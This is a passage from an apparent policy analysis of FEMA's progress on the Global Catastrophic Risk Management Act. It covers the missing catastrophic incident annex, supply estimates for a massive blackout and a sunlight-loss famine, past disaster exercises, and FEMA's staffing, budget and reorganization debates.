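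| Long loss of infrastructure | A list of how an outage affects each sector, and a way to ration help | Partly met |
| Legal powers | Tables of laws and waivers that apply to outages | Mostly met for outages |

The tables of legal powers are a good start. Under the Defense Production Act, for instance, federal agencies can make companies fill priority orders first. They can also arrange voluntary agreements that let competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law, so rival grocery chains might share trucks and warehouses. The President has delegated power over priority orders for agricultural resources to the Department of Agriculture, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act doesn't list as a partner.

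The arrangements with allies are weaker. FEMA's plan describes a system for bringing in foreign aid after the President declares a major disaster. The State Department, FEMA and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) led this system, but the government shut down USAID in 2025. More importantly, the system handles offers of aid but doesn't commit allies in advance to provide it. If an ally promised to send 50 large transformers, it could store them ahead of time. Without that preparation, it may have none to spare.

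In a 2023 FEMA survey, 51% of adults believed they were prepared for a disaster, up from 42% in 2017. They may have been thinking of a few days without power, so the survey is weak evidence of how many could manage for several weeks with no help from any level of government.

FEMA could build a first draft of the strategy from these documents, but it would need to adapt them to the Act's assumptions that the state government is gone and the Army Corps of Engineers may be unavailable. The power outage annex partly fits these assumptions because it instructs federal agencies to treat local capacity as insufficient as soon as several jurisdictions lose power, but it still assumes that state governors and tribal leaders will ask for federal help.

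### Has the Secretary added the annex?

There is no public record that the Secretary has added the annex to any of the four plans. The evidence that it does not exist is suggestive but incomplete:

- The Response and Recovery plan names no annex for catastrophic incidents in general, but it came out so soon after the Act that a new annex would hardly have been ready.
- The 2025 power outage annex leaves the Act out of its tables of relevant laws. The same tables leave out the Stafford Act, on which the whole annex depends, so the omission means little.
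- The summary and recommendations of FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* don't mention the annex. They cover 2023, so they would not show later work.
- Global Shield's September 2024 meeting with FEMA officials and members of Congress was still about how to carry out the Act.

FEMA may have written the annex and restricted access to it. The prevention plan is secret, and the Response and Recovery plan allows for classified annexes. FEMA might also have an unfinished draft, or believe that its existing annexes do what Congress wanted.

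A completely secret annex seems unlikely, however, because the law requires the strategy to include campaigns that tell the public what help to expect. State officials, charities and companies would also need to know their roles. FEMA could classify details such as the location of stockpiles and publish the rest. Most likely, the Secretary has not formally added an annex, though FEMA may have done some of the work.

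FEMA has revised its biological, nuclear and power outage annexes since the Act passed, so a lack of planning staff probably isn't the whole explanation. Those revisions started from existing documents, and the new annex has no deadline. The next good opportunity is in March 2027, when the Response and Recovery plan is due for its four-yearly review. FEMA has said its updates will take account of new laws.

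Congress could ask the Secretary whether each plan has the annex, on what date it was added, and whether any part is classified. The dates matter because the one-year period for the exercise runs from them.

### A blackout affecting 50 million people

Two past blackouts give a rough idea of what the strategy would have to provide. Hurricane Katrina cut off power to far fewer people than the 2003 blackout, but for much longer. According to FEMA, power returned to Alabama, Florida and Mississippi within two weeks, while Louisiana took almost another month. A blackout as large as the one in 2003 and as long as the one after Katrina could leave 50 million people without power, 40 million of them for two weeks and the other 10 million for six.

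The federal government usually advises households to store a gallon of water (3.8 liters) per person per day. A diet of 2,000 calories a day, the standard used on American food labels, would take about 0.57 kilograms of flour, rice or similar dry food. A large truck can carry about 20 tonnes. Suppose for now that taps and shops stop working immediately and nobody has any supplies at home:

| | First two weeks | Next four weeks |
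| --- | --- | --- |
| People without power | 50 million | 10 million |
| Water per day | 189 million liters | 38 million liters |
| Truckloads of water per day | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Dry food per day | 28,600 tonnes | 5,700 tonnes |
| Truckloads of food per day | 1,430 | 290 |

Warehouses could not hold enough bottled water for a catastrophe on this scale. Every 10 million liters in storage would last 50 million people 76 minutes. Ten million packaged meals, at three a day, would last them about an hour and a half. If only one person in ten needed federal supplies, either stock would still run out within a day.

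Delivery would be just as difficult. If each truck needed two days to load, drive, unload and return, the water alone would require about 19,000 trucks with drivers and fuel. Delivery would be even harder under the Act's assumptions, because roads and communications may be damaged and the military may be unable to lend any trucks.

The strategy would therefore have to keep tap water flowing. Suppose generators can power all the region's water plants and pumps. FEMA warns that about 15% of backup generators fail after 24 hours of continuous use. If the failures were spread evenly, 7.5 million of the 50 million people would lose their water. The truckloads of water needed would drop from 9,500 a day to about 1,400. One working generator at a large water plant could replace hundreds of trucks.

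Diesel stored for more than a year starts to form sediment that can damage generators. FEMA notes that deliveries may fall short even when there is plenty of fuel, and acknowledges that the federal government has few generators of its own. Buying more generators for water plants, testing them regularly and arranging fuel deliveries in advance would probably save more lives than the same money spent on bottled water.

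Supplies at home would help too. If half of the 50 million people had enough food and water for two weeks, the number needing help in those weeks would fall to 25 million. Total need over the six weeks would drop by 36%. But a family of four would have to store 56 gallons of water, which weighs more than 200 kilograms. Many people in small apartments have no room for that, and poorer families may not be able to afford two weeks of extra food. FEMA estimates that rural Alaskans have five to seven days of perishable supplies, that city residents in the state have less, and that those with low incomes may have none.

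The cheapest way to feed people is probably to keep private food distributors operating. Feeding 50 million people on dry staples would take about 1,430 truckloads a day, and the companies that supply that many people already move more than that because ordinary groceries are heavier. They would need fuel, open roads, some way to take payment, and police protection if people began looting. The federal government could provide or arrange much of this without owning the food.

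People would also leave the areas facing longer outages. FEMA plans to keep essential services running where power should return within two weeks, partly so that those places can take these people in. If 4 million of the last 10 million people without power left after two weeks, the areas still without power would need 40% less food and water. Those who left would still need to eat and drink, but they would be in places with working taps and shops.

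This approach follows from FEMA's decision to use limited resources where they will help the most people. It also concentrates emergency deliveries on areas with long outages and either many residents or many people who can't or won't leave. That is a defensible way to ration help, but a small rural community could wait a long time. In the example, the last 10 million people are a fifth of the population but account for 43% of the total need, because they go without power for so long. The annex should state who makes these choices if the governor cannot.

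Six weeks may be optimistic, because a large power transformer takes about one to two years to buy, build and install. Utilities share spares, but transformers often fit only the system they were built for. If an attack destroyed many transformers at once, people might have to leave parts of the region until replacements arrived.

### Food after a loss of sunlight

If a nuclear war or a very large volcanic eruption blocked sunlight for years, trucks might have little food to carry. The Act does not mention famine, but a famine that killed many people in the United States would fit its definition of a catastrophic incident.

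The United States starts with an advantage because it grows far more grain than its people eat directly. Feeding about 340 million people 2,000 calories a day would take about 71 million tonnes of grain a year. In recent years American farmers have typically grown around 380 million tonnes of corn alone, much of which goes to livestock, ethanol plants and foreign buyers. If people ate the corn themselves, the country could survive the loss of most of a harvest:

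| Corn harvest lost | Corn left | Americans it could feed for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 190 million tonnes | All of them, with more than half left over |
| 80% | 76 million tonnes | All of them, with very little left over |
| 95% | 19 million tonnes | About a quarter |

The last row matches the 2024 assessment's estimate for an eruption in the central United States, after which losses could last several seasons. The shortfall would be 52 million tonnes a year, so covering three years would require a reserve of 156 million tonnes, or about two-fifths of one normal corn harvest. That is a huge amount of grain, but it could be stored. Any wheat, rice or potatoes that survived would reduce the amount needed.

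These numbers cover only calories. People can't stay healthy on corn alone, and some of the grain would spoil. Farmers would have to slaughter most of their animals before they ate the grain that people needed, and the government would have to make this decision within weeks. The time of year would also matter, because stocks are highest just after the autumn harvest and lowest in late summer. The fifth element of the strategy covers lost infrastructure, but section 7305 doesn't specifically require planners to prepare for lost harvests.

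Several other foods might help. Farmers could plant crops that tolerate cold, such as potatoes, or move crops into simple greenhouses. Seaweed grows quickly, and factories can make sugar from wood or grow edible microbes on natural gas. People already produce food in some of these ways, but no country has used them to replace a failed national harvest, so it is uncertain how fast production could expand. A sensible plan would store enough grain to last until it does, instead of counting on new factories in the first year.

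Which of these methods would work depends on what caused the darkness. If a supervolcano erupted on another continent, American power stations, railways and factories would still work, and planners could use all of them. A nuclear war that hit the United States might destroy the infrastructure as well as the harvest. Survivors could then get little food from factories and would depend on grain stored nearby.

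Allies probably could not help in either case, since their harvests would fail too. Many countries buy American grain and would lose that supply if the United States kept its corn at home. The partnerships the Act calls for are meant to bring relief to Americans, but in a worldwide famine the harder negotiation would be over how much food the United States would share.

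## Testing the plan and reporting back to Congress

Once the Secretary has added a strategy for meeting basic needs to the federal plans, the Administrator must test it in an exercise. Section 7306, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the exercise to "test and enhance the operationalization of the strategy" and to be part of FEMA's National Exercise Program. Under section 7308, the Secretary's final report must describe how officials developed and updated the strategy and include an after-action report on what happened in the exercise and what needs fixing. Section 7307 adds the recommendations on preparedness and new legal powers.

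As of December 2026, there is no public record of the exercise, the recommendations or the final report. Federal agencies have rehearsed their responses to several similar disasters, but none of those exercises would satisfy the Act.

### How a national exercise works

Congress created the National Exercise Program in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. The U.S. Code's *Training and exercises* requires FEMA to make the exercises as realistic as practicable, base them on current risk assessments and, where practicable, simulate "the partial or complete incapacitation of a State, local, or tribal government". This requirement came 16 years before the Act directed planners to assume that a state government had collapsed.

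FEMA runs the National Exercise Program in four-year cycles, and a committee of the President's National Security Council sets the priorities. For 2017 and 2018, the program's objectives included delivering lifesaving help after a catastrophe (FEMA, 2017). FEMA must also hold a National Level Exercise at least every two years, which ends with thousands of people taking part. The Act requires only an exercise within the program, so one smaller than a National Level Exercise could be enough.

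In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, officials talk through what they would do. Tabletops are inexpensive and can expose confusion over roles, such as two agencies both believing they are in charge. In an operational exercise, people do at least part of the work. They might open emergency operations centers and handle requests against the clock, or also send out staff and equipment. Officials in a tabletop could discover that nobody knows who would bring fuel to a water plant, but they would have to attempt a delivery to learn that the tanker's hose doesn't fit the plant's generator. The Act does not specify which kind of exercise to hold, though the word "operationalization" suggests more than a discussion.

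Planning follows much the same steps for both kinds. If FEMA wanted to test the strategy against a long blackout, it might proceed like this:

1. *Objectives.* Planners choose a few measurable goals, such as supplying water to 500,000 people within three days without help from the state government or the military.
2. *Scenario.* They write a story that makes participants attempt this. An attack has destroyed transformers in several states, the governor's office does not answer, and the armed forces are at war.
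3. *Injects.* During the exercise, organizers give participants new information that calls for a decision, such as the news that 15% of the backup generators have failed.
4. *Simulation.* Organizers play the part of anyone who is absent. In this exercise, they would leave most calls to the state unanswered.
5. *Evaluation.* Observers compare what participants do with what the plan told them to do. Participants then discuss what went wrong while they still remember it.
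6. *Corrective actions.* The organizers write the after-action report and an improvement plan, which should give each problem to a particular office with a deadline.

### Exercises on asteroids and solar storms

NASA and FEMA have rehearsed an asteroid impact five times since 2013. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4 After Action Report* (2022) covers the fourth exercise, held on 23 and 24 February 2022, ten months before the Act became law. It tested how federal, state and local officials would respond. In the scenario, according to SpaceNews, officials had six months' warning of a small asteroid that hit North Carolina.

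About 95 people, including officials from FEMA, the State Department and foreign space agencies, attended the fifth planetary defense tabletop exercise on 2 and 3 April 2024. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* describes the scenario, in which an asteroid somewhere between 60 and 800 meters across had a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years. An impact could affect nobody or as many as 20 million people. Senior American officials predicted that Congress probably wouldn't pay for a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid until an impact was certain.

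Participants also noted that no disaster plan exists specifically for an asteroid impact, and suggested adapting one written for another catastrophe. The Act's annex would be a good candidate, since it is supposed to work whatever the cause. But the 2024 exercise could not have tested a strategy for feeding and sheltering survivors, because the whole scenario took place 14 years before the impact.

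The space weather exercise of 8 and 9 May 2024 came closer to the Act's subject. Space weather means disturbances from the Sun, which can disrupt power grids, radio and GPS. More than 35 departments and agencies took part. Most federal officials were in Maryland, while state, local and tribal officials were at FEMA's regional office in Denver. NASA's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* (2025) describes the scenario, in which two clouds of solar material hit the Earth in January 2028. The second caused a long blackout in Denver, and officials later found a damaged transformer at the airport.

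The finding most relevant to the Act was that the United States has no detailed interagency plan for space weather that settles who makes the final decisions about scarce resources. Very few agencies had followed a 2019 federal guide's instruction to check how vulnerable they were to space weather. FEMA staff also told the forecasters they would "rather have more information with less certainty" than wait for precise forecasts.

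By coincidence, the largest geomagnetic storm in more than 20 years began during the exercise. Officials rarely act on a finding so quickly, but within days FEMA and the forecasters had rewritten a daily briefing to explain the likely effects instead of the solar physics.

NASA also reports that 93% of participants who gave feedback thought the exercise had improved communication between agencies. This is weak evidence of readiness, because people can find a discussion useful without being able to carry out the plan. The exercise left out private companies, which own much of the equipment that would need repair. State and local governments kept working in the scenario, and participants discussed getting help from the military, so the exercise did not test the Act's hardest assumptions.

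### National Level Exercises

The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) describes the largest exercises in the program. The 2022 scenario was an earthquake and tsunamis in the Pacific Northwest. In the 2024 scenario, a hurricane hit Hawaii and damaged Honolulu's harbor, while cyberattacks in Guam made it harder to bring in supplies. Hawaii is a good place to practice feeding people who are cut off, but in this scenario the mainland could still help.

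The current exercise began in April 2026 and ends in 2027. In its scenario, terrorists use cyberattacks to damage critical infrastructure. Participants include the state of Colorado and the trade association for investor-owned electric utilities. The published objectives concern cybersecurity, coordination and public information more than food, water or shelter.

None of these exercises could satisfy section 7306 without an annex, because the exercise has to test the strategy in the annex. Until that strategy is written, participants cannot follow it and observers cannot compare their actions with it. The deadline of one year "after the addition of the annex" does not by itself rule out an earlier exercise, and FEMA could learn a lot by rehearsing a draft, but it would probably still have to test the final version.

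Most of the exercises would also have fallen short if an annex had existed:

| Exercise | Kind | Run by | What it lacked besides an annex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | Operational | Department of Health and Human Services | Leadership by the Administrator; failed state governments |
| Asteroid, February 2022 | Discussion | NASA and FEMA | Failed state governments |
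| Asteroid, April 2024 | Discussion | NASA and FEMA | Any survivors to feed or shelter |
| Space weather, May 2024 | Discussion | NOAA, NASA, the National Science Foundation and FEMA | Failed state governments; an unavailable military |
| National Level Exercise 2024 | Operational | FEMA | A disaster that also limited help from the mainland |
| National Level Exercise 2026 | Operational | FEMA | A focus on basic needs |

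If the Secretary added the annex when the response plan comes up for review in March 2027, FEMA might still be able to test it by rewriting a later part of the current exercise. The new scenario would have to take Colorado's government out of the response and require participants to deliver supplies without military help. There may not be enough time, since the two-day asteroid and space weather exercises each took about six months to plan.

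### Crimson Contagion and the pandemic that followed

Crimson Contagion was a pandemic exercise held a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the main exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019, after preparatory events that began in January. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and 87 hospitals, and more than 35 operations centers opened for it.

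HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a new influenza virus that tourists carried home from China. The exercise started 47 days after the first American case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Many of the problems it revealed soon became familiar:

- HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but could not order other departments to help, and did not have the money to reimburse them.
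- Officials were unsure whether the Stafford Act covered a pandemic, and therefore whether FEMA could spend its disaster relief fund on one.
- The country could not make enough masks, needles, drugs or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same imports.
- States did not know how to request supplies, or why federal officials turned some requests down.
- HHS and FEMA used different information systems and sent separate briefings to the White House.

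HHS issued the Crimson Contagion report in January 2020 and declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on 31 January. The report had recommended that HHS and FEMA write their roles into their plans. HHS led the response at first, as planned, but FEMA took over on 19 March. The federal COVID-19 plan, finished six days earlier, did not provide for this change. The DHS inspector general's *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021) found that FEMA had no strategic guidance clearly setting out who did what.

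The auditors also found that FEMA had a written process for dividing up ventilators but not for masks and other protective equipment. One state asked for 6 million N95 masks. FEMA approved 4.5 million and recorded the delivery of 1.4 million, but its officials could not tell the auditors what happened to the rest of the request.

HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. But officials had only five months between the exercise and the emergency, too little time to build mask factories. FEMA had never handled a national pandemic, and it was soon managing 57 major disaster declarations at once.

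But officials could have agreed on who was in charge without any factories, and HHS noted that officials had already been confused about the Stafford Act in earlier exercises. The exercise also tested only a response led by HHS. FEMA could have learned more if the organizers had put it in charge halfway through. An exercise under the Act should include a similar change of leadership, because planners have to assume some of the usual leaders are unavailable.

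Several more reports then described the same problem. In January 2021, FEMA's *Initial Assessment Report* (2021) acknowledged gaps in the agency's plans, procedures and policies, and made 57 recommendations. That September, DHS OIG again recommended that FEMA and HHS define their roles in a pandemic, and FEMA agreed. In December 2022, the month the Act became law, the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that the government had repeated the failures of its response to Hurricane Katrina.

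NASA's follow-up to the 2022 asteroid exercise shows that agencies can do better than this. The exercise revealed 11 gaps, and two years later NASA published an update on all of them that shows what remains to be done. A new telescope for finding asteroids was on track to launch in late 2027, but the country still lacked adequate radar, and the strategy for countering misinformation had not improved.

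The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that FEMA had no formal system for following up on lessons and corrective actions. The Congressional Research Service reports that DHS has since created a program to do this, but still suggests that Congress check whether agencies use the findings.

Section 7308 would not solve this problem by itself, because it requires the Secretary to send Congress an after-action report but not to say later whether anyone fixed the problems it describes. Congress could ask for a list of who must make each correction and by when, followed by an update a year later.

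### What is on record

The Congressional Research Service's overview of National Level Exercises, updated in July 2026, does not mention the Act or describe any exercise as a test of its strategy. FEMA does not publish the results of these exercises, so it could have tested a restricted annex without outsiders knowing. Unless it did, the exercise has not happened. Neither the exercise nor the final report is due yet.

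The Secretary has published no recommendations under section 7307 either. The 2024 assessment's general recommendations are not a substitute, because they do not identify new powers agencies would need to carry out the strategy.

The earlier exercises suggest several recommendations that the Secretary could make to Congress now. Congress could let whichever agency leads the response to a catastrophe assign work to other departments and pay for it, even when the Stafford Act does not apply. It could give HHS an emergency fund for vaccines and medical supplies, since HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a severe new influenza appeared. It could also require satellite companies to report when they lose a satellite or control of one. NASA found that no law requires this, although officials might need the information to tell a solar storm from an attack.

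## The staff, money and direction available to DHS and FEMA

FEMA probably still has enough people to write a catastrophic incident annex and run an exercise. But it lost more than a fifth of its staff between January 2025 and June 2026, and as of July 2026 it had no strategic plan. Its leaders also want states to handle most disasters themselves, although the Act requires planners to prepare for cases where states are unable to do so.

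### Which offices would do the work

The Act assigns its duties to the Secretary and the Administrator but doesn't name any office beneath them. FEMA and DHS's Science and Technology Directorate commissioned the first assessment, so they are the most likely to commission the next one.

The part of FEMA called Resilience is probably responsible for the exercise. It includes the National Preparedness Directorate, according to FEMA's grant notice *Fiscal Year 2026 National Incident Management System (NIMS)* (2026), and that directorate has traditionally run the National Exercise Program. Early versions of the bill also fit this, since they would have made FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience a co-chair of the interagency committee.

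The annexes would also need FEMA's response staff, because the most important one belongs in the Response and Recovery plan. When several offices share a duty with no deadline, each can easily leave it to the others. Congress could ask the Secretary to name one official responsible for the annexes.

### How many people FEMA has lost

GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) gives these figures for the whole agency. Fiscal years run from October to September.

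| Period | Left | Hired | Average number of employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 2,767 | 3,952 | 22,855 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 2,791 | 4,275 | 23,863 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 4,321 | 2,907 | 25,134 |
| 1 October 2025 to 16 May 2026 | 2,545 | 134 | 21,742 |

In the last of these periods, 19 people left FEMA for every one it hired, because of a hiring freeze that lasted from January 2025 until May 2026. Frank reported from federal personnel data that FEMA had 20,300 employees by June 2026, 22% fewer than in January 2025.

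GAO does not count planners or exercise staff separately, so nobody outside FEMA can tell how many remain. FEMA lost 5% of its headquarters staff and between 4% and 14% of staff in each region through buyouts and early retirements alone. It lost a much larger share of its senior executives. FEMA usually has 95 to 100 of them, and 58 left in the year after President Trump's inauguration, compared with about 13 in a normal year. Writing the annex requires many federal agencies to agree on who does what, and experienced officials are the ones who know whom to contact at those agencies.

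Planners may also have less time to plan. In April 2025 FEMA gave every full-time employee a disaster role and required them to be available for deployment, so someone drafting an annex could be sent to respond to a hurricane. The former FEMA administrator Craig Fugate told Frank that hiring in the following year focused on operations, not policy. That makes sense for an agency short of responders, but it doesn't help FEMA meet a long-term planning duty.

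FEMA rescinded its strategic plan in May 2025, saying that the plan's goals were unconnected to the White House's priorities or to FEMA's mission. It intended to write a new one that summer, but waited for advice from a presidential review council, which missed its deadline three times. Officials told GAO they were "wandering around in the dark". DHS agreed that FEMA needs a strategic plan and a proper analysis of its staffing, but wanted to wait for a confirmed Administrator. Cameron Hamilton has held that post since August 2026, so this reason for delay no longer applies.

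The cuts could have gone much further. FEMA's offices recommended a staff of about 23,000 for fiscal year 2026, but the plan FEMA sent to DHS in December 2025 proposed 11,383. That is fewer than the 13,500 people FEMA deployed after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, and a blackout affecting 50 million people could require far more.

Unions, nonprofits and local governments sued over the staff reductions in January 2026, citing the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which forbids the Secretary to substantially reduce FEMA's capability. In September a federal judge ruled that the plan to halve the workforce violated the protections Congress had given the agency (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half was unlawful*). The ruling makes another cut of that size harder but does not bring back the staff who have left.

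A FEMA spokesperson quoted in Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says* said the agency was prepared for the 2026 hurricane season and was keeping its workforce stable. In House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson* (2026), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said the cuts had damaged FEMA's ability to respond to disasters. FEMA has reversed some of the damage by offering new appointments to on-call staff whose contracts it had let lapse and by restarting training programs.

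FEMA grew for the two years after the Act passed, so staff cuts do not explain why there was no annex by January 2025. Staffing may matter more now, because a smaller agency tends to put urgent work first.

### Where the money would come from

No known budget line names the Act. If there is one, it is most likely in the detailed budget justification that FEMA sends to Congress each year. Without a separate line, work under the Act has to compete for funding with everything else done by the offices responsible for it.

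Most of FEMA's discretionary budget request for fiscal year 2027 is for the Disaster Relief Fund, which mainly pays for aid after disasters. The administration asked for $28.38 billion, the largest yearly request ever for the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Most planners' salaries have to come from the rest of the request, which is less than $5 billion.

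Even so, writing the annex should be affordable. Ten planners at $200,000 a year each in pay and overheads would cost $2 million a year, or about 0.04% of $5 billion. A large exercise would cost more, and buying generators or storing grain to prepare for a catastrophe could cost billions. FEMA could therefore write and test a strategy without new money, but could not carry out much of it without more funding.

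DHS has also faced delays in getting approval to spend money. Congress did not pass the department's 2026 appropriations until 30 April 2026, seven months into the fiscal year, and agencies generally cannot start new projects before they have a full-year budget. From June 2025 to April 2026, the Secretary also had to approve every contract or grant above $100,000, a rule that would have applied to almost any research contract for a risk assessment.

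The administration proposed cutting $1.3 billion from FEMA's preparedness grants to states and local governments, arguing that many are wasteful or duplicate other programs. IAEM (2026), an association of emergency managers, replied that the cuts would effectively dismantle programs that are central to the national system. A bill from House appropriators would give FEMA's programs as a whole $34.1 billion, over $2 billion more than the year before, according to Davidson (2026), in *House Republicans look to boost FEMA funding*.

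### The March 2025 order on preparedness

On 18 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order stating that states, local governments and individuals should play a larger part in preparing for disasters. The rationale is that people near a danger usually know best how to prepare, and that taxpayers save money when states build sturdier infrastructure beforehand. The order also fits the part of the Act meant to make households and communities less reliant on government relief.

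The order put the President's national security adviser in charge of several projects, three of which bear on the Act:

- *A National Risk Register*, due in November 2025, would identify and put numbers on natural and malicious risks to national infrastructure and the people who use it. Officials are supposed to use the numbers in setting federal budget priorities.
- *A review of continuity policy*, due in September 2025, would recommend changes to the plans that keep the government's essential functions running.
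- *A review of preparedness and response policy*, due in November 2025, would reconsider when the federal government is responsible for a disaster and move away from an "all-hazards" approach, which builds the same basic capabilities for every kind of disaster.

The register could supply some of the numbers missing from the 2024 assessment, but could not replace it, because the register concerns national infrastructure and may leave out catastrophes that begin by accident, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. The continuity review covers largely the same topics as the report that the Act's sponsors dropped in October 2022. The national security adviser leads the review and is better suited to the role than the Secretary, because the adviser works for the President and can more easily press cabinet departments to take part.

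The preparedness review is more likely to conflict with the Act. The catastrophic incident annex is an all-hazards plan, meaning it has to work whatever the cause of the disaster. If officials wrote plans only for particular risks, they might have nothing ready for a disaster they had not foreseen. But a focus on the largest risks could help if it moved attention from ordinary floods to nuclear war or an attack on the power grid.

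Congress could ask the national security adviser for the register and both reviews, and ask whether any of them covers a state government that has stopped working. If none does, the order leaves the annex's central problem unsolved.

### The FEMA Review Council

President Trump created the FEMA Review Council in January 2025, co-chaired by the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense. Its May 2026 report advised putting states in the lead, paying out aid faster and limiting aid to the most damaging disasters, as Frank reported.

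There is a good argument that having states handle more of the small disasters would free more FEMA staff to prepare for and respond to catastrophes. Critics have long complained that FEMA spends money on events that cause only a few million dollars of damage. In June 2026 it was still managing response or recovery work for 1,079 disaster declarations. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 4% of its disaster workforce was available for new work.

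The argument fails if the government cuts FEMA's staff in proportion to its smaller workload. FEMA would then have no more spare capacity than before, and its employees would get less practice, because they learn to run shelters and move supplies in ordinary disasters. The council recommended that FEMA review how many people it needs. That review would be a good time to count the staff required for a catastrophe in which states cannot help.

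The council thought its proposals should take effect in phases over two to three years, and many of them probably need new laws. Cutting federal help before states build their own capacity would leave both levels of government weaker. FEMA is still helping states support each other. Its 2026 grant notice offers $3 million to strengthen the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, under which states lend one another staff and equipment. The compact is much less useful in a catastrophe that hits forty states than in a hurricane that hits two.

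### Hamilton's definition of emergency management

In September 2026, Administrator Hamilton issued a memorandum that narrows FEMA's definition of emergency management. The memorandum defines it as "the strategic coordination of emergency services" to protect lives and property and keep operations going, according to Gardner (2026) in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*. An older FEMA training page, *Emergency Management*, defined it as creating the framework within which communities "reduce vulnerability to hazards and cope with disasters".

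Hamilton called the change a return to the basics. After his confirmation, he had said FEMA must become more agile, cut red tape and deliver help faster, and had warned that foreign adversaries were trying to weaken the country. A narrower definition could help an overstretched agency decide what to stop doing.

The definition fits the Act only in part. Protecting life and keeping operations going are among the annex's main purposes, but the annex also has to cover preparations made years ahead, such as better domestic supplies of essential goods and agreements with allies, which are hard to describe as coordinating emergency services. The definition also seems to depend on there being services to coordinate, but if a city's fire department and hospitals have stopped working, somebody has to replace them.

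The memorandum cannot cancel duties Congress put into law, but it can influence which ones FEMA's staff work on first. Hamilton could prevent a conflict by stating that preparation under the Act is part of FEMA's mission.

On 20 October Hamilton told state officials to build enough money and emergency capability to handle most disasters without federal help, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'* (2026), an article on a progressive news site, summed up the message as "You're on your own", which leaves out the word "most". Hamilton's position allows for federal help in the worst disasters, which are the ones the Act is about.

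Brown (2026) reported in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that the administration's handling of disaster declarations had left states unsure what support to expect. Frank noted that in July President Trump denied aid to four Democratic-led states that met the federal requirements. A state that cannot predict federal decisions may save for the wrong disasters, and its savings will not help without staff to spend them.

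### Making FEMA independent

The FEMA Act of 2025 (H.R. 4669) would take FEMA out of DHS and make it a separate agency whose Administrator reports directly to the President (U.S. House of Representatives, *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025*, 2025). Representatives Sam Graves, a Republican, and Rick Larsen, a Democrat, who lead the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, introduced the bill together.

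Supporters of an independent FEMA say that poor relations between Secretaries of Homeland Security and FEMA Administrators have harmed disaster response, and that independence would give the agency clearer lines of authority. Opponents say a reorganization would take time and money without fixing the most urgent problems. Both arguments appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026). One advantage for the Act would be that a cabinet-level Administrator could approach the Secretary of Defense or Energy as something closer to an equal, though the President would still decide who sits in the cabinet.

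The bill creates a difficulty because sections 821 to 825 of the U.S. Code divide the work between the Secretary and the Administrator, on the assumption that the Administrator works for the Secretary. It would transfer FEMA's existing functions to the new agency, along with several of the Secretary's, such as directing the federal team that responds to nuclear incidents. The Congressional Research Service does not list the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act among the laws whose functions would move, but its list is incomplete. The bill's 21 responsibilities for the Administrator include preparing for catastrophic incidents but do not mention global catastrophic risk.

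A duty that the law gives to the Secretary is not obviously one of FEMA's functions. If Congress made FEMA independent without reassigning those duties, the work would divide like this:

| Duty | Who would be responsible | Likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate the assessment | The Secretary and the Administrator | They would lead separate agencies, and neither could settle a disagreement |
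| Add the annexes | The Secretary | FEMA would maintain most of the plans |
| Run the exercise | The Administrator | The Administrator would have to wait for the Secretary's annex |
| Report to Congress | The Secretary | The Secretary would report on an exercise that another agency ran |

Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that assigns the annexes and the final report to the Administrator, and could set a deadline at the same time. The assessment could stay a joint duty, because DHS would keep its research directorate and its work on cyberattacks and terrorism.

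In other ways the bill suits the Act better than the administration's policies do. It would require an all-hazards strategy and keep the Administrator responsible for continuity planning. It would also restore FEMA's National Advisory Council, a panel of outside experts that the Trump administration disbanded. The Review Council disagrees with the bill about FEMA's relationship to DHS and FEMA's role in disaster operations.

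The House committee approved the bill by 57 to 3 in September 2025, and it had 87 cosponsors by the end of June 2026. Associations of emergency managers, cities and counties support it. Supporters testified in July that it would make aid easier to get (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*). As of 10 July, nobody had introduced a Senate version. The bill will expire if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

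### Partners that have closed or shrunk

Of the partners listed in the Act, only the US Agency for International Development (USAID) has effectively disappeared. The State Department took over its remaining programs on 1 July 2025. The State Department is also on the list, so the Secretary can still consult it about foreign aid, but many of the specialists are gone. USAID paid for the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which forecasts food shortages around the world and went offline for several months in 2025. The network's expertise would be valuable in planning for a worldwide harvest failure.

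Several other partners became smaller in 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services announced plans to cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000. The Environmental Protection Agency said it would have 12,448 employees, down from 16,155 at the start of the year, and would close its research office. About 3,900 NASA employees applied to leave. These agencies may have fewer people who can estimate the risk from a pandemic or check the science in a new assessment.

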